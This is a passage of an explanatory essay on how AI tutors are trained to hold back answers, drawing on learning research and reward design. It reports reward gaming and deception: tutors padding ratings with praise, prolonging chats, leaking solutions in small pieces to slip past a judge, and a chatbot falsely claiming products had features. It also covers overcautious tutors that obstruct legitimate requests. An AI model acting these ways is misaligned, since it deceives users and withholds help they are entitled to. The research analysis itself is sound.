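Harder practice led to better recall after a week, with no difference in forgetting time, but a single round of feedback reversed the advantage. Kliegl and colleagues explain both results with a bifurcation model. Without feedback, practice strengthens only the words a person recalls, and a difficult recall strengthens a word more than an easy recall does. Harder practice therefore leaves a few very strong words and many weak ones, while easier practice leaves more words of moderate strength. Over the week, these moderate words fall just below the level needed for recall, so a two-second reminder is enough to bring them back.

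Most tutoring software gives feedback during practice, and Kliegl and colleagues expect no reversal in that case. They didn't test this, but they cite an experiment by Storm and others in which feedback during practice preserved the benefit of testing on every later test. The reversal is more of a concern for a tutor that leaves pupils without an answer in one session and corrects them in the next. It is also a problem when comparing two tutors, because pupils of one can do better on the first delayed test and pupils of the other on the second.

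Feedback also has to come soon enough after the attempt. People who guess wrongly and then study the right answer often learn it better than if they had never guessed, but Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) found that this benefit disappeared when a brief delay separated the guess from the answer. Correcting a pupil's mistake immediately is therefore different from giving the answer before the pupil has tried.

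### Difficulties that don't help

In 2018, RMIT University in Melbourne released Sans Forgetica, a free typeface with letters that slant backwards and have pieces missing. Its designers hoped that the extra effort of reading it would help students remember what they read. In 2020, Taylor, Sanson and colleagues reported experiments with 882 people in which the typeface gave no benefit and, with word pairs, made recall worse. Geller, Davis and Peterson also found no benefit that year. The Bjork Lab page cites an earlier study, by Diemand-Yauman and others in 2010, as evidence that hard-to-read type can be a desirable difficulty. But deciphering broken letters gives students practice in a skill that the exam doesn't test.

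Even a kind of difficulty that generally helps may have no effect. In the first experiment of *Exploring Whether Making Second-Language Vocabulary Learning Difficult Enhances Retention and Transfer* (2025), some people learned vocabulary in large sets and others in small ones. Large sets made early practice harder, but the two groups did equally well on the tests. Difficulties can also interfere with one another. The Bjork Lab describes research on advertisements in which varying a repeated advertisement helped memory when the repetitions were close together and harmed it when they were far apart, perhaps because people no longer connected the new version with the old.

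In science lessons, whether difficulty helps depends on what the teacher wants students to learn. Bjork and colleagues tested desirable difficulties in web-based lessons for college and middle-school students. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Science of Learning and the Learning of Science* reports that, in their work, spacing and interleaving could improve retention but sometimes made it harder for students to work out general principles, because each part of a science lesson builds on the one before. In a lesson on which planets could support life, students retained more when they answered questions in their own words than when they filled in blanks. Questions that required students to combine a planet's mass with its distance from its sun lowered performance during the lesson but raised it on new questions 48 hours later.

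The strongest case against difficulty for beginners comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once. A pupil who has never solved an equation has to compare the current line with the goal, look for a step that would bring the two closer, and remember what has already failed. This effort can leave little capacity for noticing the general pattern that the pupil needs for the next equation.

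Sweller and Cooper (1985) compared two ways of practising algebra. Some students solved every problem themselves, while others studied a worked example, with each step written out, before solving a similar problem. The second group finished the practice faster and then solved similar test problems faster and with fewer errors. Their advantage didn't extend to problems with a different structure.

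Worked examples also lose their advantage as learners gain experience. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to write programs for industrial control circuits. Worked examples were better at first, but with experience the difference disappeared, and eventually solving problems became the better method. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that people who already know a procedure gain nothing from reading each step but must still attend to it. Many courses therefore fade their examples, leaving the last step blank, then the last two, until the learner is solving the whole problem.

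These findings are compatible with the Bjorks' theory, which concerns knowledge people have already stored in memory. A pupil who has never seen anyone subtract 7 from both sides of an equation has no memory of that step to retrieve.

### The dispute over complex material

In *Not New, but Nearly Forgotten*, Van Gog and Sweller (2015) argued that the benefit of testing shrinks or disappears as material becomes more complex. They measured complexity by element interactivity, meaning how many things a learner has to consider together. An equation is more complex than a list of Swahili words because each step depends on the rest, while the words can be learned separately. They cited experiments in which students who studied worked examples and then solved problems did no better later than students who only studied examples. The title refers to research from the early twentieth century that they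 also cited.

Jeffrey Karpicke and William Aue replied the same year in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials*. They objected that van Gog and Sweller had no way to measure element interactivity and so applied the idea inconsistently. They also objected that none of the worked-example experiments had varied it. The review had also left out studies that found benefits with complex texts. Where testing had failed to help, Karpicke and Aue attributed this to the task, since students either recalled single words from sentences or recalled material immediately after seeing it. They calculated that the worked-example experiments together pointed to a small positive effect of testing.

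Karpicke and Aue have the stronger argument about complexity in general, because the testing effect holds for long science texts and so doesn't depend on simple material. Their point about timing also follows from the new theory of disuse. A student who solves a problem right after reading the solution to one just like it still has the method at high retrieval strength, and so should gain little. But a small effect is limited support for a mathematics tutor, and van Gog and Sweller were right that the size of the benefit for vocabulary is a poor predictor of the benefit for procedures.

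### Productive failure

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, has argued that beginners can benefit from attempting problems they have almost no chance of solving. In what Kapur calls productive failure, students first spend a lesson inventing solutions to a problem that involves a concept they haven't been taught. A teacher then explains the standard solution and compares it with theirs. In one problem, students see how many goals three footballers scored each year for 20 years and must devise a measure of who was the most consistent. They try averages, graphs and year-to-year differences, and hardly anyone arrives at the standard deviation.

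In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), Kapur ran two randomised experiments comparing students who tried a problem before being taught with students who were taught first. Both groups learned to carry out the calculation well. The students who tried the problem first understood the concept better and did better on unfamiliar problems, and those who had produced more solutions tended to learn more.

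Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for attempting problems before instruction. The advantage ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 where the lessons followed Kapur's design closely. A correction for publication bias raised the overall estimate to 0.87, but such corrections normally lower an estimate, so it would be unwise to rely on that figure. Teaching first worked better for pupils in the second to fifth grades (aged about 7 to 11). Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) found the same with fifth-year primary pupils learning about energy-efficient lighting. When the material was more complex, teaching first also led to better results on unfamiliar problems.

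Productive failure requires a problem that students have enough intuition to start on and that allows more than one approach. Students have to attempt it themselves, and the teacher then has to explain the correct solution in full, using what they tried. Bjork and Bjork allow for something similar when they say that learners should succeed at generating an answer "or at least succeed in activating relevant aspects" of what they know, which may make later study more effective. Productive failure is therefore a reason for a tutor to delay an explanation but not to leave it out.

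### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven faced this problem in software long before chatbots. They worked on Cognitive Tutors, programs from Carnegie Mellon University that follow a student's work, mark each step right or wrong, and offer hints on request. The last hint usually gives the step away. In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007), they asked how a tutor should balance giving information against withholding it. Students who get too much help can finish the exercise without thinking about it, while those who get too little waste time, practise mistakes or give up. Macina and colleagues borrowed the name "assistance dilemma" for their 2026 paper on training tutors.

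In Koedinger and Aleven's examples, added difficulty helped students learn in some cases but not in others. With a tutor for the programming language LISP, students who received immediate feedback finished much sooner than those who didn't and learned about as much. With a tutor for spreadsheet formulas, students learned more when the program let them make a plausible error and then helped them find it. In geometry, students understood more when they had to name the rule behind each step, although this left them less time to solve other problems.

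The following year, Koedinger, Pavlik and colleagues expressed the trade-off as a rate of learning:

learning per unit of time = [P × B₁ + (1 − P) × B₀] / [P × C₁ + (1 − P) × C₀]

P is the chance that the student succeeds at a step, B₁ and B₀ are the benefits of success and failure, and C₁ and C₀ are the times they take. More help raises P but usually lowers B₁. In an invented example, success takes 10 seconds, failure takes 30, and failure teaches nothing. With heavy help, a student might succeed 95% of the time and gain 1 unit of benefit per success, which averages 5.2 units a minute. With light help, the student might succeed 70% of the time and gain 3 units per success, or 7.9 a minute. With no help, the student might succeed 10% of the time and gain 5 units per success, or 1.1 a minute.

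Nobody knows these quantities for a given pupil and step, and they change as the pupil learns. If pupils learn a great deal from failing and then getting a good explanation, as in productive failure, B₀ is high and the best amount of help falls. Koedinger and Aleven regarded the dilemma as unsolved, but the formula does rule out always telling or always asking.

### Conditions a tutor can be checked against

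Bjork and Bjork praise Hodges and Lohse's proposal that desirable difficulties can be identified in advance as those that are relevant to the task, new to the learner and potentially solvable. The evidence on feedback, beginners and delayed tests suggests a few more conditions, each of which can be checked in a tutor that withholds the solution to 3x + 7 = 22.

1. The effort goes into what the pupil is supposed to learn. Choosing which operation to undo first qualifies. Decoding an obscure hint, or persuading the chatbot to help, doesn't.
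2. The pupil can't already do the step with ease. If the last four equations took a few seconds each, another question about subtracting from both sides adds little, and the tutor should move on or return to the topic after a gap.
3. The pupil knows enough to make a sensible attempt. Someone who has never seen an equation solved should first get a worked example, unless the tutor is deliberately setting up a problem to explain afterwards. If the pupil keeps failing, the tutor should give more help.
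4. The pupil actually makes the attempt. The conversation should contain a step, a guess or a reason that came from the pupil before the tutor supplied it. Silence followed by "just tell me" doesn't count.
5. The correct answer arrives soon after the attempt, with an explanation of what went wrong. A session that ends with the pupil still stuck fails this condition, however good the questions were.
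6. Pupils taught this way do better on an unaided test days or weeks later than similar pupils who got the answer sooner. No transcript can establish this, and Sans Forgetica would have looked promising without such a test.

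## What the learner does and what the model is scored on

The conditions for a desirable difficulty are mostly about the pupil, but training acts on the tutor. After each conversation, a typical reinforcement learning method makes an adjustment of roughly this form:

change to the model = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the tutor's words more likely

The pupil's words don't appear in the last term, so the pupil's work counts only if the reward depends on it. If the reward depends on something that usually accompanies work, such as a long conversation, the tutor can learn to prolong conversations instead.

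### Four meanings of "effort"

In discussions of tutoring, "effort" can mean the learner's mental work, the difficulty of the task, how much the tutor's text leaves out, or how much computation the model uses for its reply. Learning depends on the mental work, which nobody can observe directly.

A harder task doesn't always make a pupil work harder. De Bruin, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation*, describe an experiment by Seufert and others in which 67 people used more strategies for working through the material as tasks got harder, up to a point, and then used fewer. People can also find a task taxing without putting much effort into it. For this reason, another group cited by de Bruin and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with separate items for the effort people choose to invest and the load they passively feel.

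Leaving steps or answers out of a tutor's reply doesn't guarantee that the pupil will work them out. A curious pupil told only "x = 5" might work backwards to see why it is right, while a pupil told only "Think harder" might ask another chatbot. Training can make a tutor give either reply reliably, but it can't determine what the pupil does next.

The model's computation has even less to do with the pupil's effort. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring in one-hour sessions for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Twelve of the AI tutors cost between 7 cents and $21.24 a session to run, but the most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, produced about the same learning gain as a model costing a twentieth as much. It was also the slowest, typically taking 31 seconds to reply, and people generally sent fewer messages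 to slower tutors. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies went with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These are only correlations, and the verbal sessions didn't show them. Still, waiting for replies leaves a pupil less time for practice.

Some research applies spacing to the training of the model itself. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on one task after another and has it revisit old examples so that it doesn't lose earlier skills. The review schedule (1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days) comes from research on human forgetting, with a "day" defined as the amount by which the model's internal numbers change over the first 24 training steps. With a small model, this method scored 61.5% on average across three benchmarks, compared with about 55% for review at fixed intervals, although part of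 the gain may come from a second component that limits how far the model changes during review. *When to Review* (2026) uses SuperMemo-2, a scheduling algorithm from flashcard software, to bring back texts that the model currently predicts badly. Both methods help a model retain what it was trained on, but no person learns anything in these experiments, so they are not evidence about how a tutor should treat a pupil.

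### Three tutors under different rewards

Suppose three tutors each teach 100 similar pupils to solve 3x + 7 = 22. The telling tutor writes out the full solution at once. The eliciting tutor asks for a step, responds to what the pupil writes, gives more help after each failure and explains the solution at the end. The obstructing tutor replies "What do you think?" to every message and never explains anything. Before the lesson, 20% of each tutor's pupils can solve equations like this. All the numbers in the table are invented.

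| Possible reward | When it arrives | Telling | Eliciting | Obstructing | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating (1–5) | End of conversation | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 | Telling, eliciting, obstructing |
| Tutored problem solved | End of conversation | 98% | 80% | 25% | Telling, eliciting, obstructing |
| Conversations with answer leakage (fewer is better) | End of conversation | 100% | 10% | 0% | Obstructing, eliciting, telling |
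| Minutes spent | End of conversation | 1 | 6 | 11 | Obstructing, eliciting, telling |
| Messages from the pupil | End of conversation | 1 | 5 | 9 | Obstructing, eliciting, telling |
| Attempts by the pupil | End of conversation | 0 | 3 | 5 | Obstructing, eliciting, telling |
| Gain on a new equation, in percentage points | Minutes later | +40 | +35 | +2 | Telling, eliciting, obstructing |
| New equation solved in an unaided test | Three weeks later | 28% | 45% | 21% | Eliciting, telling, obstructing |

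The eliciting tutor ranks first only on the delayed test. This ranking assumes that the Bjorks' findings carry over to learning algebra with a chatbot, so it isn't evidence that they do. If they do, most of the convenient rewards would train the wrong tutor. Rewards for pleasing the pupil or finishing the exercise favour a tutor that gives the answer, and rewards for withholding or for visible activity favour one that obstructs the pupil.

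A user rating measures how the pupil feels about the conversation when it ends. A model can raise its ratings in ways that have nothing to do with teaching. The telling tutor, for example, could probably raise its rating from 4.6 to 4.8 by praising the pupil's question. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that ratings are higher for replies that agree with the user, that automatic judges built to mimic human preferences give longer replies higher scores, and that people think assertive replies are more factual than they are.

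Success on the tutored problem is easy to check, but it does not show whether the pupil worked out the answer. If the tutor's solution is still on the screen, the pupil only has to copy it.

A penalty for answer leakage depends only on what the tutor writes, and the obstructing tutor avoids it completely. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, make the same point in a review of about 88 papers on language-model tutors: a tutor that keeps to a limit on help has not thereby helped anyone. The penalty makes more sense in combination with a reward for success:

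reward = (share of problems solved) − λ × (share of conversations with leakage)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. With the invented numbers, the telling tutor scores 0.98 − λ, the eliciting tutor 0.80 − 0.1λ, and the obstructing tutor 0.25. If λ is below 0.2, the telling tutor scores highest. If it is above 5.5, the obstructing tutor does, because the penalty for the eliciting tutor's occasional slips brings its score below 0.25. In between, the eliciting tutor scores highest, with 0.70 when λ is 1. This range is wide, but it depends on the pupils. If the eliciting tutor could get only 30% of a weaker class to the answer, the upper limit would drop from 5.5 to 0.5 and the lower limit would rise to about 0.76, so no value of λ would put it first. A tutor could also score well on this reward by giving the solution away in pieces too small for the judge to count as leakage.

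The number of minutes, messages and attempts depends on what the pupil does and is available from the log as soon as the conversation ends, but it rises with confusion as well as with useful work. A tutor could raise all three counts by asking needless questions or splitting one step into four. It could also raise the minutes by replying more slowly. Counting only correct attempts would exclude wrong guesses, but the tutor could still raise that count by setting easier problems.

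A new problem is a better test because the pupil has to produce the solution. In the table, the telling tutor's pupils still score slightly higher a few minutes after the lesson because the worked solution is fresh in their minds. Rereading gave students a similar early advantage in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments. A tutor could also raise this score by drilling pupils in a procedure that fits the test's format.

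Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with simulated students and found that the students improved about as much on a new problem whether or not the tutor tended to give away the solution, so the training still needed a separate rule against giving it away. The trained tutor also stopped asking students to work independently. Independent work helps students over several problems, but the tutor was rewarded at the end of one.

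The delayed unaided test is the closest of these rewards to the definition of learning, but it is slow and noisy. One pupil's answer is weak evidence about the tutor, because it also depends on good days, other lessons and help from siblings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 45% and 28%, a researcher would need roughly 120 pupils with each tutor for that one comparison, and reinforcement learning makes a very large number of comparisons. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which frequent rewards are easy to learn from but easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to learning but noisier. Of the papers they coded, ten measured human learning directly, and only one of these tested transfer or delayed retention.

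A policy could raise its score even on a delayed test without teaching better. If the obstructing tutor drove away its weaker pupils, the average among those who took the test would rise. Researchers can prevent this by counting everyone who started. They also have to decide how to treat time. The telling tutor's pupils gained 8 points over their starting level in one minute, while the eliciting tutor's gained 25 points in six minutes, or about 4 a minute. Ten told solutions wouldn't necessarily add 80 points, but the pupils who finished early could have used the other five minutes to practise alone. A fair comparison would give every pupil the same total time.

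### Why users may mark difficulty down

Ratings are the easiest of these signals for a company to collect from real users. But pupils give them when a desirable difficulty looks worst, after they have done the extra work and before it has helped them. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train language models for users' well-being, similarly objects that feedback from single sessions is cheap to collect but favours whatever feels good at the time. It adds that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and would find them hard to turn into frequent training signals.

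There is also a psychological reason to expect low ratings. *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* describes the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis, which holds that learners take mental effort as a sign that they are learning badly and so avoid methods that would help them. De Bruin and colleagues report a meta-analysis by David and others that fits this idea. The more effort people felt they were making, the less they thought they were learning. The link between perceived effort and actual results was weaker and was mediated by what people believed about their learning.

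Students can be badly wrong about how much they have learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with classes in which Harvard physics students worked on problems, using the same handouts and solutions in both. Working on problems raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations but lowered the feeling of learning by 0.56. Students were also keener to have all their physics classes taught as lectures than through problem-solving. If the two classes had been candidate replies from a chatbot, training on these students' ratings would have made the lecture more likely.

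*Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviews evidence that covers a much longer period. Carrell and West studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to calculus teachers at random, gave them common exams and required them to take follow-up courses. Teachers with higher ratings contributed more to results in their own course but less to results in later ones. Braga and others found the same pattern among about 1,200 students at Bocconi University in Italy. A teacher whose students do well on the final exam may therefore not have prepared them well for the next course. Kornell and Hausman speculate that the less popular teachers may have created desirable difficulties. The Air Force teachers could also see the exams in advance, so some of the popular ones may have taught to the test.

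Optimising for ratings can make the mismatch worse. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, using ratings from another language model. When that model rated shopping conversations immediately after they ended, satisfaction rose during training but the value of the customers' choices fell, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K screen the customer wanted, although neither did. Results were better when the rating model was first shown a simulated outcome of the purchase.

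A tutor's developers could try the same thing by showing raters a pupil's later test result before asking for a rating. But they would need a reliable way to simulate that result, because the conversation changes what the pupil knows, whereas a product's features stay the same whatever a chatbot says about them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes adding longer-term measures to the reward, such as signs that users are losing skills. That would address the timing if someone can measure the loss reliably.

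In some studies, people did not penalise difficulty. In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in active sessions than in lectures, perhaps because they were more experienced learners than the Harvard students. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), the form of AI help that users found most mentally demanding did not make them more frustrated. However, the study's baseline group reported high understanding despite having the lowest scores.

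Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, found a clearer exception. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, some people answered a chatbot's guiding questions, while others read an explanation or saw only the correct equation. The questions took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted that people would find the questions more of a burden, but people found them less frustrating than the explanations, rated the feedback as more helpful, and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on an immediate test of the practised skills. The extra six minutes may account for some of that advantage.

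The chatbot in that experiment helped people correct 64% of their errors, and those who corrected more were less frustrated. This is a correlation, but it suggests that users may object mainly to difficulty they don't overcome. If so, users would rightly rate the obstructing tutor poorly and might rate a good eliciting tutor fairly, but their ratings would still be a poor measure of learning. Compared with people who saw only the correct equation, those who received any kind of explanation or tutoring rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations higher but did not reliably score higher on the test. A tutor trained on these ratings could therefore raise them by adding explanations that teach very little.

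### When the user wants the answer

Even a perfect measure of learning would be the wrong reward for a conversation in which the user has no wish to learn. Let p be the probability that the user is there to learn, b the harm of telling someone who would have benefited from working the answer out, and a the harm of withholding it from someone who only needs it. Withholding does less harm on average when

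p × b > (1 − p) × a, or equivalently p > a / (a + b)

If withholding an answer from someone who only needs the answer does as much harm as giving it to someone who is there to learn, the chatbot should withhold only when the user is more likely than not to be there to learn. If withholding would do nine times as much harm, as it might for a nurse checking a dose, that probability has to exceed 90%. In a mathematics program that a school has set up for practice, the user is almost certainly there to learn, and withholding does little harm if not. In a general-purpose chatbot, the probability is often low, and it may be unclear from the request why the user is asking. The chatbot can then ask whether the user wants a hint or the solution, which takes the user a few seconds.

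Some people who do want to learn also have good reasons to ask for the answer. A chemistry student may need the value of x to get on with the chemistry. A beginner may want a worked example to study, which is often the better method for beginners. De Bruin and colleagues discuss a review of what happens when learners can opt out of a task, in which Sidi and Ackerman argue that opting out isn't necessarily a sign of low motivation, since a learner may sensibly give up on something too hard and put the effort where it will do more good. A tutor that sees only one conversation has little basis for overruling that judgement.

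On the other hand, what people ask for during homework can conflict with what they want from their education. A student may want a tutor that withholds answers and still want the answer the night before a deadline. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays on whether AI changes what it means to learn, written by 49 students, typically aged 17, at three German-speaking schools in Switzerland. In 26 of the essays, students described AI that would support their thinking instead of replacing it, for instance by asking questions or giving feedback without the solution. One student admitted, "I just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain". Another wrote that students under stress easily slip into casual use of AI. These were school essays on a leading question, so some students may have written what they thought their teachers wanted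 to read.

When those two wishes conflict, the case for withholding answers is strongest if the learner chose that arrangement beforehand, knows it is on and can switch it off. For younger pupils, a school or parent may reasonably choose. The case is much weaker if a company decides for adults who haven't asked for lessons, and weaker still if the chatbot gives the false impression that it can't solve the problem.

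The reward should reflect this choice. When someone has asked only for a result, a correct and clear answer should score well, and a counter-question should lower the score. If they have asked to learn, the reward should depend on what they can later do alone. Even then, the tutor can give the answer on request and continue the lesson. Tonight it can explain why x is 5, and two days later it can ask the pupil to solve 4x + 9 = 33 without help.

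## Making a model hold back the answer

The easiest way to make a chatbot withhold an answer is to tell it to. A company can begin every conversation with instructions, normally hidden from students, to give hints instead of solutions. This doesn't change the model, so nobody has to design a reward, and the company can revise the instructions at any time.

ChatGPT's study mode runs on instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy, according to the company's *Introducing study mode* (2025). The instructions lead ChatGPT to ask guiding questions, give hints and set quizzes. OpenAI chose instructions over training so that it could respond quickly to feedback from students, and it accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" in return. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best. According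 to OpenAI's help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

Google concluded early on that "simply improving prompting wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool" (Heymans, 2025, *Guided Learning in Gemini*). It therefore trained LearnLM, a family of models for teaching, and built its abilities into Gemini 2.5, the model behind Guided Learning when that mode launched in August 2025. Heymans, Google's vice president for learning, gives no figures for how far prompting fell short.

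OpenAI and Google state almost the same principles. OpenAI lists active participation, managing cognitive load, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), curiosity and useful feedback. Google's *Evidence-Based Exemplar* (2025) has the first four and replaces feedback with adapting to the learner. Neither list includes spacing or retrieval practice, although both products offer quizzes. Managing cognitive load also often means making a task easier. These principles may well produce some desirable difficulties, but the designers don't seem to have started from the idea of desirable difficulty.

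Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a learning mode. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* compares it to a tutor whose questions help students find the answers themselves. Anthropic first tested the mode in April 2025 and opened it to everyone that August, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude’s new ‘learning modes’ take on ChatGPT’s Study Mode*.

A mode that withholds answers can't make students do the work if they can turn it off. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* describes Guided Learning as "making you do the work", but Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* points out that switching back to direct answers is easy. ChatGPT users can also leave study mode in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI now lets parents schedule study hours, during which a teenager's new chats start in study mode,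 and lets some institutions that use ChatGPT Edu require the mode. Neither setting covers custom chatbots or projects inside ChatGPT, and students can still open another company's chatbot.

### What the companies' behaviour documents ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, and they use them in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) settles conflicts between instructions with a chain of command, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's requests. In one example, a developer has told a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade student (aged about 14) to give hints and not the full solution to a problem about the sides of a garden. The student tries to get the tutor to drop that instruction. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the tutor stays friendly and asks how they might turn the description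 into an equation together. The same example appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in May 2024, more than a year before study mode.

The tutor in this example withholds the answer because the developer outranks the student, not because withholding helps anyone learn. If the developer had asked for full solutions, the model should have given them. When a student asks ChatGPT to solve an equation outside a tutoring product, the model should follow the student's request. It may politely push back if a request seems to go against the user's own interests, but it has to respect the user's final decision, and OpenAI forbids it to pursue goals that nobody has given it. A chatbot that follows these rules could offer a hint first, but it should give the answer if the student still wants it.

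In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith come closer to the Bjorks' concern. They ask Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, but they accept the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Askell and Carlsmith consider the situation different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. They also want Claude to be open about not helping fully, which would rule out a tutor that pretends not to know the answer.

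According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. A preference for teaching people who want to learn could therefore influence the model's training, but a few sentences in a long document are unlikely to make the model a consistent tutor.

Models also don't always follow these documents. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. These figures cover requests of every kind, so compliance in tutoring could be higher or lower.

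### Enforcing a limit from outside the model

An instruction to withhold the answer is hardest to follow when a frustrated student keeps asking and can see that the model knows it. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, calls withholding in this situation "refusal-under-knowledge" and argues that instructions alone won't achieve it reliably. Pisan, of the University of Washington Bothell, built a tutor for two undergraduate courses on data structures. A commercial language model writes the replies, and other software limits how much they can reveal.

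The limit is one of eight rungs on a ladder that Pisan designed for programming. The last column of the table shows what each rung might look like for 3x + 7 = 22.

| Rung | Help with a programming exercise | Possible equivalent for the equation |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "This one takes a couple of steps. Keep going." |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "You need the x that makes both sides equal." |
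| H2 | Point to a concept, slide or definition | "Look at your notes on inverse operations." |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | "What could you subtract from both sides?" |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words, without code | "Undo the addition, then undo the multiplication." |
| H5 | Work through a different problem | "2x + 5 = 17, so 2x = 12 and x = 6." |
| H6 | Give an outline with the key lines blank | "3x = __, so x = __" |
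| H7 | Show the full solution | "3x = 15, so x = 5." |

Before each reply, an ordinary program uses a record of the skills the student has mastered to set a ceiling, the highest rung the tutor may use. Students who have mastered less get a higher ceiling, which fits the evidence that beginners benefit from more help. Stronger students get a lower one so that they have to struggle more. If a question involves several skills, the program uses the student's weakest one to set the ceiling. During an exam the ceiling drops almost to H0, and only an instructor can unlock H7.

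This program never reads the student's message, so a student can't raise the ceiling by arguing. A small language model does check whether the message includes an attempt at the code, and if so, the ceiling rises to at least H4. But a student who fooled this check would gain only a description of the approach in words.

A second program removes solution code from the reply. On risky turns, another language model then checks whether the draft stays under the ceiling, again without being given the student's message. This model can send the draft back for revision, and if the new version still contains forbidden code, the student gets a standard pointer instead.

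Pisan set four criteria that the tutor had to meet:

- No C++ solution reaches a student in a set of deliberate attempts to extract one.
- The judge sends back no more than 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and the software never blocks such a reply or cuts code from it.
- Under pressure, at least 95% of replies stay within the ceiling, according to a stronger model that reviews them afterwards.
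- Nobody passes an exam by manipulating the grader or because the grader breaks down.

The second criterion treats over-refusal as a failure. Pisan considers it the more harmful error, since students who find the tutor too stubborn will go back to an ordinary chatbot. But the criterion counts only help that the supervising software stops. A tutor that answered every message with "What do you think?" would never give more help than its ceiling allows, so it could probably meet all four criteria.

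Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students, some honestly stuck and others trying to get the solution out of it. In the first run, the judge sent back 43% of the replies to honest students. The reviewing model rated only 54% of replies as within the ceiling, but it had rejected legitimate citations because it didn't have the course materials they referred to. Correcting for this raised the figure to about 77%.

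Several of the other faults came from the limits on the tutor. The ceiling for a confident student with faulty code was too low to allow any useful debugging hint, so the judge kept rejecting reasonable help. The tutor also invented citations, because its instructions required it to base every claim about the course on retrieved materials, even when the search had found nothing relevant. After Pisan stopped it from writing code, it sometimes named the exact bug, which also gives away the answer. In the final run, the judge rejected no replies to honest students, and every reply stayed within the ceiling.

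Each run had only about two dozen turns. A tutor that broke its limit on one turn in ten would still get through 24 turns without a breach about 8% of the time. Pisan had also used these scripted students to find the faults, so the last run wasn't a fresh test.

Pisan does not claim that students learn more with this tutor. A planned study would compare it with no tutor and with a version that an instructor has allowed to explain solutions, testing students without any tool two weeks after a unit. One reason to be cautious about the result is that learners in many of the memory experiments saw the correct answer soon after their attempt, whereas this tutor normally never shows it. Students can still find out whether their code works if the course lets them run it against tests.

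### Training on examples and preferences

Pisan didn't train a model, although Adak and colleagues list the system among reinforcement learning methods. Other researchers have changed the model itself to make it less likely to give the answer.

The first approach was to train a model to imitate good tutoring. In 2024, Jiayu Liu and colleagues trained SocraticLM on 35,000 mathematics tutoring dialogues that language models had produced by playing different roles. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested SocraticLM a year later, it gave away the solution in 40.4% of conversations. It was also worse at mathematics than the model it started from, scoring 84.4% rather than 89.3% on a standard set of school word problems. Adak and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2024 study by Shashank Sonkar and others, in which training on dialogues between students and tutors harmed a model's factual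 accuracy and reasoning.

Imitation training gives a model examples of what tutors write but doesn't show why one reply is better than another. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same message and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In a separate 2024 paper, Sonkar and colleagues used artificial pairs of this kind to discourage direct answers.

*LearnLM* (2024), by a team at Google, describes training a model to follow instructions about teaching style rather than to teach in one fixed way. The training examples include an instruction stating the style wanted. A teacher or developer can then ask for hints in one lesson and worked examples in another. This fits the evidence that the right amount of help depends on the learner, but whoever writes the instruction has to decide how much to withhold.

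In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) took the student's response into account in preference training. According to Adak and colleagues, Scarlatos's team scored a tutor's reply on its teaching quality and on the probability, estimated by a model of the student, that the student would respond correctly next.

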